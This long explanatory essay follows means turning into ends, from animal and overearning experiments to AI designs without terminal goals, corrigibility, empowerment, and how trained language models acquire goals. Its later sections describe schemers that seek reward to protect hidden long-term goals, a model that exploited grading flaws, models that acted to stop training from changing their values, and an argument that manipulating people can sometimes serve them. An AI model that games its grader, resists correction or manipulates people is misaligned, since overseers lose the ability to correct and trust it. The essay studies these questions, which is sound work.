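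Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the TD account in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022). They gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. According to the TD account, the dopamine response to each drop shouldn't grow with experience, because the mice could come to expect sugar in that setting, but it did grow. Jeong's team proposed that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. Lechen Qian and colleagues defended TD learning in 2025, arguing that it could explain dopamine signals in a related task if the model described the animal's situation suitably, and that the backward-looking account explained them less well.

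On either account, a signal could take over some of the juice's role in learning, so the dispute matters less for the question of means and ends than for neuroscience. It is also uncertain how far this applies to tokens people earn. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes a classroom game that gave out tokens on an unpredictable schedule to produce reward prediction errors. The pupils became more engaged, but nobody measured whether the errors occurred.

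### Points and chocolates

Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, define a medium as something, such as points or money, that people get for their effort and can exchange for what they want, but that has no value in itself. They found that adding a medium can change what people choose. In one of their experiments, described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. A second group could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven, knowing that 50 to 99 points would buy the vanilla and 100 the pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and exchanged their points for pistachio.

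The points changed neither the work nor the ice cream. Hsee and colleagues say the points created an "illusion of advantage", because 100 points sounds better than 60. A medium can also make an uncertain reward look certain, or hide the diminishing benefits of extra effort. In each case, people misjudge what the medium is worth as a means. It is simpler to suppose that the students used the points as a guide to which option was better, as people often use prices and exam marks, than that they acquired a terminal desire for points within a few minutes.

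In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee et al. tested whether people also earn more than they can use. Bownds (2013) quotes their description of the method. For five minutes, each participant could relax and listen to music, or press a key to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise. A certain number of noises earned one chocolate. In the next five minutes, participants could eat their chocolates but not earn more, and they had to leave behind any they didn't eat. They knew all this in advance, and their only objective was to make themselves as happy as possible. Saving for an emergency or for one's children therefore couldn't explain why anyone earned too much.

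Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that people who had to listen to 20 noises to earn each chocolate earned 10.7 on average and ate only 4.3. People who had to listen to 120 noises per chocolate earned 2.5. According to HuffPost, the first group had predicted that they would eat 3.75, so they knew their appetites fairly well. On average, each person in that group listened to about 130 noises to earn chocolates they did not eat.

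Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people worked until they were tired instead of until they had enough. They say people worked about the same amount at either rate of pay. The averages suggest this is only roughly true, because the high earners' 10.7 chocolates took about 214 noises and the low earners' 2.5 took about 300. The high earners may have eased off a little, but much less than Moos did when he already had 30 chips.

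Two further experiments help explain why. In one, participants earned jokes, which they then had to read within three minutes. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average. Participants earned 11.3 when nobody prompted them but 6.9 when the researchers first asked how many they wanted, and those who were asked were happier. People who wanted a large collection of jokes for its own sake would presumably have earned a large number even after being asked.

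In the other experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, some participants were told after earning 12 chocolates that they couldn't earn more, though they could still listen to the noise. They listened to less noise than participants without a limit and were happier. So they weren't working for the sake of working. They probably didn't want a pile of chocolates for its own sake either, since the limit would then have frustrated them. This inference is weaker, because getting what we want doesn't always make us happy.

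Earning chocolates at a computer for ten minutes is very different from having a career. In *Overearning*, the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International objected that the study was too narrow to support such a general conclusion. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that he wasn't claiming the result applies directly to real life. Some participants may also have earned a few extra chocolates in case they got hungrier than they expected, which would have been sensible when each one took 20 noises to earn. That could explain one or two spare chocolates, but it is unlikely to explain six.

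### A new end, a habit or a mistake

Someone who keeps pursuing a useless means may have come to want it as a terminal goal, may be acting out of habit, or may be wrong about what it will bring. These explanations lead to different predictions, although more than one can apply in a real case.

| | When the means stops being useful | When getting the means takes a new action | After thinking about what it is for |
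|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal goal | The agent continues | The agent learns the new action | The agent continues |
| Habit | The agent continues in familiar surroundings | The agent has no reason to learn it | The agent may stop, then lapse |
| Mistake | The agent continues until it finds out | The agent may learn it, then stop | The agent stops |

The people who earned fewer jokes after a simple question fit the last row, and the students who chose pistachio probably do too. Adams's well-practised rats fit the row for habit. Most of what Wolfe's chimpanzees did needs none of these explanations, because their interest in the chips depended on how useful the chips were. So the experiments give little evidence that a means readily becomes an end, at least within minutes or weeks.

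Allport's everyday examples are less controlled, but some are more convincing because the behaviour lasts for years. He describes a mother who didn't want her son and at first looked after him for fear of what the neighbours would say, or in the hope of support in old age. Later the son is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. She isn't mistaken about what she will get out of it, and habit doesn't explain her loyalty well either, because each crisis requires her to do something new. She seems to want her son's good for its own sake.

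This goal may not have grown out of her earlier motives. Caring for the child may have awakened an inborn capacity for attachment, in which case her fear of the neighbours only kept her near the child long enough for this to happen. Allport rejects this explanation, but his example doesn't rule it out. Similarly, the sailor may have enjoyed the sea from the start while also needing the wages. To show that a means had *become* an end, one would need to establish that the person had no independent liking for it, which is very hard to do with people.

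None of these studies involved an agent without inborn drives. The chimpanzees wanted chips because they already wanted grapes, water or a way out of the room. An experimenter can feed a rat until it is full or spoil one of its foods, but the rat still feels thirst, pain and fear. If it had no drives at all, no reward or punishment would work to train it, and it would soon die. Even the urge to finish a task, which Allport treats as independent of any basic need, might come from an inborn dislike of leaving things undone.

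If Allport is right, an animal can end up with more terminal goals than it was born with, and can lose the original ones without becoming indifferent. That would make it less like a purely instrumental agent, because some of its means would have become ends. The experiments include no case in which desire arose where there was none before.

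## Designs for agents with no terminal goal

An experimenter can't remove all of a rat's drives, but a programmer can decide what an artificial agent starts with. Some AI researchers have considered giving an agent no terminal goal, mainly because they think this could make it safer.

Their concern comes from the *instrumental convergence thesis* in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI whose only terminal goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay would have a reason to stay switched on, since it could then count more sand, and a second reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. Bostrom notes that this second reason applies only to terminal goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental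 goals as it learns more.

If so, the terminal goal is the part of an AI that would be hardest to correct. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed looking for ways to make AI systems *corrigible*, or "able to be corrected". *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains that a corrigible AI would reliably cooperate with its programmers, even as it became more powerful and even if its goals weren't quite right. Since agents give up instrumental goals easily, an agent with only instrumental goals might be entirely corrigible.

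### The cake and the restaurant

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts. But they have no cocoa powder, and while they are out getting some, they do care about the oven, the eggs and the milk, because they still need them for the cake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with an unstated constraint not to make the other steps much harder.

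In the next example, a chef's only terminal goal is a restaurant's long-term success. A customer orders a chocolate cake, so baking one becomes an instrumental goal. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so he or she avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any likely dish might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, so this one also puts the eggs back where the others will look for them, or tells the others where the eggs are. The chef's constraints therefore include being predictable and keeping others informed, which people also want from a corrigible AI.

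Instrumental convergence also looks less threatening here. Most tasks in the restaurant need clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake might grab all of these, but a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed leaves them for others and wipes down a counter when it's convenient.

Suppose plates, counter space and money are the only things that nearly every goal in the restaurant requires. A chef who protects them will rarely get in anyone's way, whatever that person ultimately wants. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the chef's own terminal goal may be unnecessary. They suggest building an AI with no terminal goal that simply avoids interfering with widely useful subgoals (instrumental goals that form part of a larger plan) throughout the world. It would also try to be predictable and make it easy for others to find out what it was doing.

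They don't offer a formal definition of this agent. To find one, they propose taking a class of optimisation problems, splitting each into subproblems, and working out what constraints each subproblem needs so that solving it doesn't interfere with the others. They also suggest training a system alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks and observing the results.

The proposal depends on strong instrumental convergence. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges how arguments about dangerous AI rely on it. If convergence is weak, an AI is less likely to seize resources for its own ends, but an AI that protected widely useful things would also protect fewer of the things particular people need.

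The examples are convincing about instrumental goals, but the constraints in both come from a terminal goal. Spilling the milk matters because of the cake. An agent with no reward would be indifferent to a molten oven, so Wentworth and Lorell need another reason for it to respect the constraints.

### Objections to dropping the terminal goal

MIRI's Max Harms, who thinks corrigibility should be the central design goal for advanced AI, objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end. Two agents who know they want the same thing will keep each other informed whether or not their current tasks are instrumental. Harms also pointed out that restaurants usually have an owner who steers the chefs, and that a restaurant without one needs more explanation. He agreed that an agent would want the processes working for it to accept correction, much as a person wants their limbs to obey them.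 But he asked how to build an AI that still accepts correction in this way after it has become far more powerful than the people in charge of it.

Harms predicted that an agent pursuing only widely useful things would be fairly easy to make, and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that the agent would do this only where it didn't interfere with other subgoals, and that it would make the batteries easy for others to use. He pictures each subgoal as an optimisation problem with constraints, and hopes that many different terminal goals will lead to roughly the same constraints.

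Harms found this helpful and restated it with an example. An agent that wants paperclips and is building a factory could check every action against its final aim, or it could restrict itself to local, reversible changes that are unlikely to ruin anything. An agent without a terminal goal has no final aim to check against, so it has to rely on good restrictions. Harms doubts that any exist, because nearly every action has some irreversible effect. A strict rule would paralyse the agent, while a looser one would leave loopholes. He thinks a corrigible agent escapes this problem by asking the person in charge whenever an action looks unusually hard to undo, but Wentworth and Lorell's agent may have no one in charge to ask.

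Another commenter suggested replacing constraints with prices. The agent would charge itself for iron, robot time or the right to make noise, and being corrigible would mean respecting this system of property rights. Wentworth said he didn't particularly expect hard constraints either, and many different goals might lead to similar property rights. Prices would make paralysis less likely, because a price discourages an action without forbidding it. But in an optimisation problem, the price of a resource is how much one more unit would improve the objective. If another kilogram of flour would let the restaurant earn 3 dollars more, flour is worth 3 dollars a kilogram. With no objective, every price is zero, so the agent would have to get its prices from agents that do have terminal goals.

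The agent would then have to decide which other agents count. One person in the discussion recalled a camping trip where a friend played dance music at full volume in the middle of the night. The others saw no harm in it because there was nobody for hundreds of metres, but this person worried about the squirrels and pigeons. Another commenter pointed out that the chefs' constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The agent can't avoid interfering with some creatures' subgoals, and it can't decide whose to protect on the basis of common usefulness alone.

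Interference is also sometimes right. Closing the restaurant for renovation stops all the chefs from working, even if it helps them later. In law enforcement and war, people try to stop their opponents from achieving subgoals. Wentworth and Lorell's agent would need a way to weigh these goals against each other, and the people affected wouldn't agree on how to do it.

Another objection is that the reasoning fails once an agent is so powerful that nobody else can constrain it. This would be decisive if the agent respected other people's subgoals only because it needed their help. But Wentworth and Lorell want this respect to be part of how the agent works, in which case it might persist as the agent gains power. It is then hard to say why the agent isn't pursuing a terminal goal.

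One commenter asked what an agent with only instrumental goals would be optimising for. An agent with only constraints could satisfy most of them by doing nothing. If it actively kept counters clear for others, its objective would be to let other agents get on with their plans. Those plans may serve the other agents' terminal goals, but they don't serve anything further that this agent wants. It therefore seems to want other agents to be unobstructed as an end in itself, which is a terminal goal, though it may be a much safer one than making paperclips.

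A different suggestion in the discussion does aim at a purely instrumental agent. A designer would take the graph of an agent's goals and remove every goal that serves no other, or link it back to another goal, until only circles remain. But as with eating and working, something outside the circle would have to make the agent prefer pursuing those goals to doing nothing. *managed vs unmanaged agency* (2026) includes the related idea that many processes could manage one another without an agent at the top, unless their cooperation itself counts as such an agent. This is close to the coherentist's network, in which the agent may want the pattern as a whole.

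Harms's own design has one terminal goal, which is to be corrigible, although the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, says Harms wants to give AI systems "no values at all". Suppose Alice sends such an agent to buy groceries, and it has time to think on the way. Harms says it should use that time to look for ways to give Alice more power and to avoid working against her interests. A clear goal thus gives the agent a use for its spare time, which a rule against getting in anyone's way would not.

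### Cooperation inside a single mind

Wentworth gave a newer argument in 2026, in the discussion of Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He suggests that general intelligence works by splitting problems into subproblems and handing them to other copies of the same problem-solving process. If each copy tried to take over the others to get its own subproblem solved, the whole system would be useless. Any highly capable general intelligence must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another, and there may be one natural way to do this.

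Byrnes and Wentworth discuss someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. The part of the mind working on the sweater might take over so much attention that the person forgets why they wanted it dry, and shrinks it in a hot dryer. Byrnes thinks people mostly avoid this because the wish to look nice, which is the only thing they actually care about in the example, stays at the back of their minds. When they do forget, they are disappointed with the result and learn from it. Wentworth replies that people quite often lose track of what a subgoal was for, even when their thinking basically works.

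If Byrnes is right, the parts cooperate because they all serve the same terminal goal, and removing that goal would remove the cause of their cooperation. Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on this explanation, and he admits that he doesn't know how the cooperation works. But even if he is right about the parts of one mind, the cooperation needn't extend to strangers. In their original post, he and Lorell concede that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city.

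### Not knowing what matters

In writings from about 1999 to 2001, Yudkowsky had explored another way to leave the terminal goal unspecified. An agent that doesn't know what matters, or whether anything does, could pursue "interim" goals until it finds out. If nothing matters, no action is better than any other, so the agent can ignore that possibility and do whatever would help if something does matter. That usually includes getting better at finding out what matters.

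For example, suppose something matters with probability q, and it is equally likely to be A or B. The agent can pick one and pursue it now, or it can first investigate which it is, with a 10 per cent risk of losing its chance to act. If it scores 1 for pursuing the right end and 0 otherwise, its expected score is 0.5q for acting now and 0.9q for investigating. Even if q is only 0.01, investigating is better, with an expected score of 0.009 compared with 0.005. If q is 0, both options score 0.

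An unknown terminal goal is therefore very different from none. This agent's interim goals are instrumental, but they serve the terminal goal of doing whatever matters. It can have that goal without knowing what it will involve, just as you can want to give a friend whatever they would like for their birthday before you know what that is. An agent without that goal would have no reason to investigate what matters. It might learn that A matters and still not care about A, at least if Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone.

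A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal recalls an argument from MIRI that supports the same conclusion. If an agent maximises expected utility but is unsure which utility function is correct, it can average the candidates and maximise the result. If two functions are equally likely to be correct, an outcome worth 10 on one and 0 on the other counts as 5. The agent then chooses as if it had a single utility function.

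The commenter wonders whether multiplying the scores on the candidate goals, instead of averaging them, would make the agent more careful. Suppose one plan scores 10 on one goal and 0 on the other, and a second plan scores 4 on both. The first plan has the higher average, 5 to 4, but the second has the higher product, 16 to 0. An agent that multiplied would avoid ruining any of the candidate goals, which sounds closer to what Wentworth and Lorell want, though it would still need some candidate goals to start with.

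### Keeping options open

An agent that doesn't know what it will want later can try to keep its options open. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how open an agent's options are, called *empowerment*. They suggested that a drive for more control could help many kinds of creature survive. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach new places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities.

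They defined empowerment as the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to its later observations. This is the most information, in bits, that the agent could send to its future self by choosing what to do:

E = max I(A; O)

Here A is the agent's action or series of actions, O is what it later observes, and I(A; O) is the mutual information, which measures how much the observation reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of different results the agent can bring about.

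Suppose an agent is in a room laid out as a five-by-five grid of cells, and it can see which cell it is in. At each step it can stay where it is or move up, down, left or right. If it tries to walk into a wall, it stays put.

| Position | Cells it could be in after one step | Empowerment | Cells it could be in after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
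| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Trapped in one cell | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, three of the five actions leave the agent where it is. If it chose all five equally often, it would stay put three fifths of the time and send only 1.37 bits. It gets 1.58 bits by making the three possible outcomes equally likely. Empowerment measures control rather than variety. If the floor were so slippery that the agent landed on a random cell whatever it did, its empowerment would be 0, even though it could end up anywhere.

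Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) reviews what simulated agents do when they maximise empowerment or something close to it. Some move to the centres of rooms and mazes, use keys, block lava and escape from predators. Others learn to run, hop, flip or open doors. Most of these worlds are simple, and the designers often told the agent how its actions would affect them. An agent that has to find this out for itself must explore first, so Cannell expects curiosity to develop as an instrumental goal.

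These agents act purposefully without a task, but they aren't purely instrumental. Empowerment, measured in bits, serves as their reward. If the agent in the room receives its one-step empowerment as reward at every step, and γ is 0.9, staying at the centre forever is worth 23.2 and staying in the corner is worth 15.8. No shaping can cancel this difference, so the agent has a terminal goal.

The formula counts the outcomes within reach, whether or not any of them is worth having. An agent that looks two steps ahead will go to the centre of the room and could stay there forever, able to reach thirteen cells but visiting none of them. A defender might answer that options are valuable only as means, and people usually do want them for that reason, but this agent values them for their own sake.

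The definition can also reward control that is useless or imaginary. Cannell mentions a computer program with a command that repeats whatever the program types. By using it, the program would determine its own observations almost perfectly while controlling nothing else. One remedy is to measure the agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on its observations. Imaginary control is a harder problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and you could physically type it. The simple formula therefore counts that money as within your reach, even though you could never work out what to type.

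### Empowering people

Cannell thinks a powerful AI should maximise people's empowerment rather than its own. People have different terminal goals, but health, knowledge and wealth help with nearly all of them, so the AI wouldn't need a detailed model of what each person values. He argues that if instrumental convergence holds, if seeking empowerment is useful to an AI, and if the AI learns models of itself and others, then a selfish AI and an altruistic one would differ only in whose empowerment they maximised. This may be true, but a small difference in design may still be hard to get right, and it can have a large effect, as changing a plus sign to a minus sign can.

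He cites early experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant tried to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader was rewarded for. In a grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader. It also moved aside to let the leader through a tunnel to a large reward if it planned far enough ahead, but otherwise it blocked the tunnel. By the table's measure, a leader in a narrow tunnel can reach only three cells in one step instead of five, so a short-sighted assistant would treat entering the tunnel as a loss of choices. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the leader's choices did better than assistants trained with direct supervision.

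More recent work has tried to extend this to groups. In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed an objective based on the long-term power of many people, meaning their ability to pursue a wide variety of possible goals. It penalises inequality in that power, so the AI can't do well just by making a few people very powerful. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports simulations in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced another's influence. A designer who gives an AI this kind of objective must therefore still decide whose power counts and how much.

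Byrnes raises a different problem: an AI can change what people want. If an AI talks someone into caring only about paperclips, the person can still take the same actions with the same results, so their empowerment hasn't changed. Byrnes makes a similar point about Demski's proposed definition of agency, on which we recognise an agent when we can predict what it will achieve but not how. Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still make clever plans to get them, so they would still count as an agent.

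Byrnes looks for a precise line between good counsel and manipulation and doesn't find one. Comparing what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing doesn't separate the two, because even plain facts can change what people want. An AI with no preference about what people end up believing would be bad at explaining anything difficult. He classes Wentworth and Lorell's proposal with attempts to limit an AI's impact, and objects that good advice can have as large an impact as brainwashing. He suspects that our everyday idea of manipulation depends on picturing free will as something without prior causes, a picture that would be of little use to an AI that could predict people well.

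Cannell replied that empowering people isn't the same as not manipulating them, and that manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He thinks every approach to making AI safe faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children. Demski is more optimistic about telling manipulation apart from legitimate influence. People often trust their future opinions, much as a novice would copy a grandmaster's moves if they could. But they don't trust all of them, and many people refuse heroin because they know they would want more of it. He calls a change of mind legitimate if it deserves this kind of trust, though he expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. Others pointed out that some cases are clear, and that people could judge the doubtful ones themselves.

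An AI that only helped people get what they wanted would have helping them as its terminal goal, and what it helped them get would depend on what they wanted. If they came to want whatever the AI suggested, that could change without limit. The AI would aim at paperclips because people wanted them, and people would want them because the AI had suggested them. Any other shared aim would fit just as well, in the same way that the values of eating and working are not fixed when each leads to the other and there is no discounting.

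## What the goals of trained language models rest on

Wentworth, Harms and Cannell could each describe what their proposed agents would pursue. The developers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, know less about their model's goals because they don't write them. They train the model and then have to find out what goals it has, if any.

### What reward does to a model

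Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The training algorithm does this by adjusting the model's weights, of which a large model has billions. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program, and a *grader* scores each attempt. The grader is often another program, which might run tests on the code. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

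Reward is only a number that scales these adjustments. Wolfe's chimpanzees ate the grapes they got, but a language model need not detect its score. When training ends, developers usually fix the weights, and the model then serves users without receiving any reward.

In the simplest mathematical models of selection, each round of training multiplies the odds of an approach by a fixed factor, which depends on how much more reward that approach earns. Suppose a model usually approaches coding tasks by thinking about what the user wants, but in 1 attempt out of 1,000 it thinks about what the grader will check. If thinking about the grader earns enough extra reward to make the factor 1.1, the two approaches are equally common after about 72 rounds, and after twice as many rounds the model hardly ever thinks about the user. If both approaches earn the same reward, the factor is 1, and the odds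 stay at 1 to 999 however long training lasts. If the model never thinks about the grader to begin with, the odds start at zero and stay there.

So the goals a model ends up with can depend on where it started, even after a lot of training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) makes the same point and calls the growth of early strategies "rich-get-richer dynamics".

The cause of a model's goal can differ from what the model now wants, just as Allport's sailor first went to sea for wages but came to love the sea itself. Reward may explain why a model tries to pass tests even if the model has never wanted reward.

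Fixed weights also make it harder to interpret a goal that persists. The TD learner's values faded because it kept learning after the reward stopped. A model with fixed weights can't unlearn anything this way, so a goal that outlasts its reward may be terminal or just uncorrected. But a language model can reason about causes, as Yudkowsky's driver did, so a better test is to change what the model believes an action will lead to and see whether it still chooses that action.

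### Reward, or something that went with it

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that a model trained on reward doesn't necessarily come to want reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward.

In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. At those moments the AI is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so the update strengthens whatever made it recognise trash and pick it up. If the AI later works out that the button causes these updates, it still has no obvious reason to seize the button. Pressing it would train the AI to press it again, and less trash would get put away.

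Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people did not come to want this above all else.

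Experiments with simple games support part of this argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. AI researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent remains competent but pursues something its designers didn't intend. The result shows that an agent need not want what its designers rewarded, but this agent may have had only a habit of running right, not a desire to be there.

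Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for game-playing agents. He assumed that an agent would learn to do tasks long before it had any concept of reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in the essay that he hadn't analysed this case, and he has since become less sceptical that training could strengthen such thoughts.

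*When is reward ever the optimization target* gives a counterexample that doesn't depend on reading. Even a simple training method can produce an agent that tracks which choice currently pays. Suppose one lever pays half the time, another never pays, and the two occasionally swap. If the agent starts out thinking the odds of a recent swap are 1 to 25, each failure doubles those odds, because a failure is twice as likely on the bad lever. After four failures the odds are 16 to 25, and after five they are 32 to 25, so the agent should try the other lever. Training can build this calculation into the weights, and the resulting agent chooses actions for the reward they are likely to bring. But such an agent has to see its payoffs while it is choosing, and a language model in use usually sees no score.

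### Goals built on earlier goals

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that the line between terminal and instrumental goals is sharp. He compares goals to genes. Plants almost never lose the genes for chlorophyll, and we could predict a good deal about their evolution by pretending that all their other genes exist to pass on the chlorophyll genes. But the chlorophyll genes have no special purpose. They evolved early, and so many later genes came to depend on them that replacing them would break too much.

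Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. We start with early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become fixed, and we build further strategies on them. What we call terminal goals would just be the ones that are hardest to replace. If this also happens in a language model, a subgoal that was useful early in training might survive because so much of the model's later behaviour depends on it.

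Other people in the discussion pointed out that many workers never grow to love their jobs, even though those jobs support everything else they do. People also come to love some things after trying them once, before building anything on them. Unlike a terminal goal, a goal that is only a means lapses when the person stops believing it works.

The last objection is a good reason to keep the distinction, however goals develop. The distinction depends on what would make a person stop pursuing a goal, whereas Ngo's account depends on how hard the goal is to replace. These can differ, since a person might be unable to stop wanting money and still want it only for what it buys.

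### Whatever survives selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to bring several of these accounts together. In their model, a motive gains influence over an AI's behaviour to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. They define an "X-seeker" as something that favours actions it believes will lead to X, and ask which X-seekers would gain the most influence.

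Three kinds of model could do equally well in training. A *reward-seeker* wants reward or something close to it. A *schemer* wants something it can only bring about later, such as a great many paperclips, and seeks reward because training would otherwise remove its influence. A *kludge* has a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn full reward, such as wanting to pass tests in one setting and to please a reader in another.

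The motives developers intend may do worse than all of these. If a grader contains a faulty test, an AI that wants to write correct code will sometimes score lower than one that wants to pass the test. But Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to find the best-scoring motive every time. They compare their model to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on the starting odds as well as the evidence. Many current models finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so training never reinforces those tricks.

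*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when reasoning about reward would prevail over task-specific skills. In this model, practice at working out what a grader wants in one task partly carries over to others. If it carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do, and gives some advantage on average, then training on enough different tasks makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks this takes. The post warns against taking the details seriously, since the model assumes, for example, that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. A commenter added that extra reasoning uses resources, which could favour simpler habits.

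### Goals taken from human text

A language model could also get its goals from the text it is trained on. Human writing is full of people who want things, and a model that can continue a story about an ambitious doctor has to represent what the doctor wants. Developers then train the model to play one character, usually a helpful assistant. On this account, the model acts on that character's goals, and reinforcement learning only adjusts them.

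Mallen and Shlegeris agree that this earlier training strongly influences current models' behaviour, but expect its influence to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. The account also makes reward-seeking harder to interpret when it appears, because a model trained on many stories about AIs obsessed with reward might seek reward because it takes itself to be such an AI.

These accounts predict different behaviour when the things that usually go together in training come apart.

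| What the model wants | If the grader rewards something users don't want | If no grader is present |
|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | It does what the grader rewards | Unclear, though it may act as if a grader could be watching |
| Something that went with reward, such as passing tests | It keeps trying to pass tests | It keeps trying to pass tests |
| Early subgoals, with later goals built on them | It gives up recent goals before old ones | It keeps the older goals |
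| A later outcome, with reward as a means | It does what the grader rewards while this protects its influence | It pursues the outcome |
| What its character would want | It acts in character, even for less reward | It acts in character |

All of these models could behave identically during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that their motives still matter, because models that behave the same in training can produce radically different results once people use them.

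### Whether a capable system needs a fixed goal

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very capable system will have one fixed terminal goal. An agent with such a goal usually has a reason to keep it, as the paperclip AI showed. This reason would explain why the goal lasts, but not how the agent came to have it.

Defenders of the assumption reply that unstable goals tend to become stable. For example, a woman might turn into a werewolf at every full moon and then want quite different things. If each side keeps undoing the other's work, both waste effort. The woman therefore has a reason to lock the werewolf up or find a cure, or the two could agree on a compromise and both pursue it. Each of these options produces an agent with steadier goals, and such agents generally get more done.

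This argument works best when an agent's goals compete for the same things. A kludge may contain motives that operate in different situations and so never conflict. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cared about exploiting flaws in the grading when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. Because the two tendencies didn't conflict, neither gave the model a reason to remove the other. Mallen and Shlegeris also think people are too quick to assume that a scheming AI must have the same long-term goal in every setting.

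However, a patchwork of motives works badly in situations that none of the motives fits. A general motive can still guide action in a new kind of task, so varied training may favour general motives over narrow ones. A system could also acquire new values to deal with new situations. People do something like this when they find that "don't steal" and "be kind" are little help in choosing a charity, and turn to moral philosophy. They usually reject or limit a new principle if it conflicts badly with what they already care about. Such reflection could make a system's goals more unified, or it could keep changing them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls such reflection the most important thing the selection model leaves out.

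In some experiments, models acted to stop training from changing their values. This is evidence that a model can treat some of its present goals as worth keeping, but not that it has only one goal or that the same goals govern its behaviour in every situation.

The dispute over whether a trained model has a single fixed goal matters less to how dangerous the model is than it may seem, because an agent whose goals kept changing could still want money, computers and freedom from interference at every stage. It also gives little reason to doubt that models have terminal goals. People who reject a single fixed goal generally think that a system has many goals, or different ones at different times, not that it wants everything only as a means to something else.

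### Whether models value means for what they lead to

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences and whether some of those preferences are instrumental. They drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question more than once, and in both orders because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. They then fitted utilities to each model's answers.

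Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle of preferences like the one with the apple, the pear and the quince. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the possible prizes. As with people, this coherence doesn't show which outcomes the models want for their own sake.

To look for instrumental preferences, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios. Each had two starting states and two end states, with a probability of getting from each start to each end. Suppose one start leads to the good end 70 per cent of the time and the other leads there 20 per cent of the time. If a model values the starting states only for where they lead, and gives the good end a utility of G and the bad end a utility of B, then

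V₁ = 0.7G + 0.3B

V₂ = 0.2G + 0.8B

Subtracting gives V₁ − V₂ = 0.5(G − B), so the values of the two starts should differ by half as much as the values of the two ends. If G is 10 and B is 0, the starts should be worth 7 and 2. A model that rated them at 9 and 8 would be valuing them for some other reason or expecting different results.

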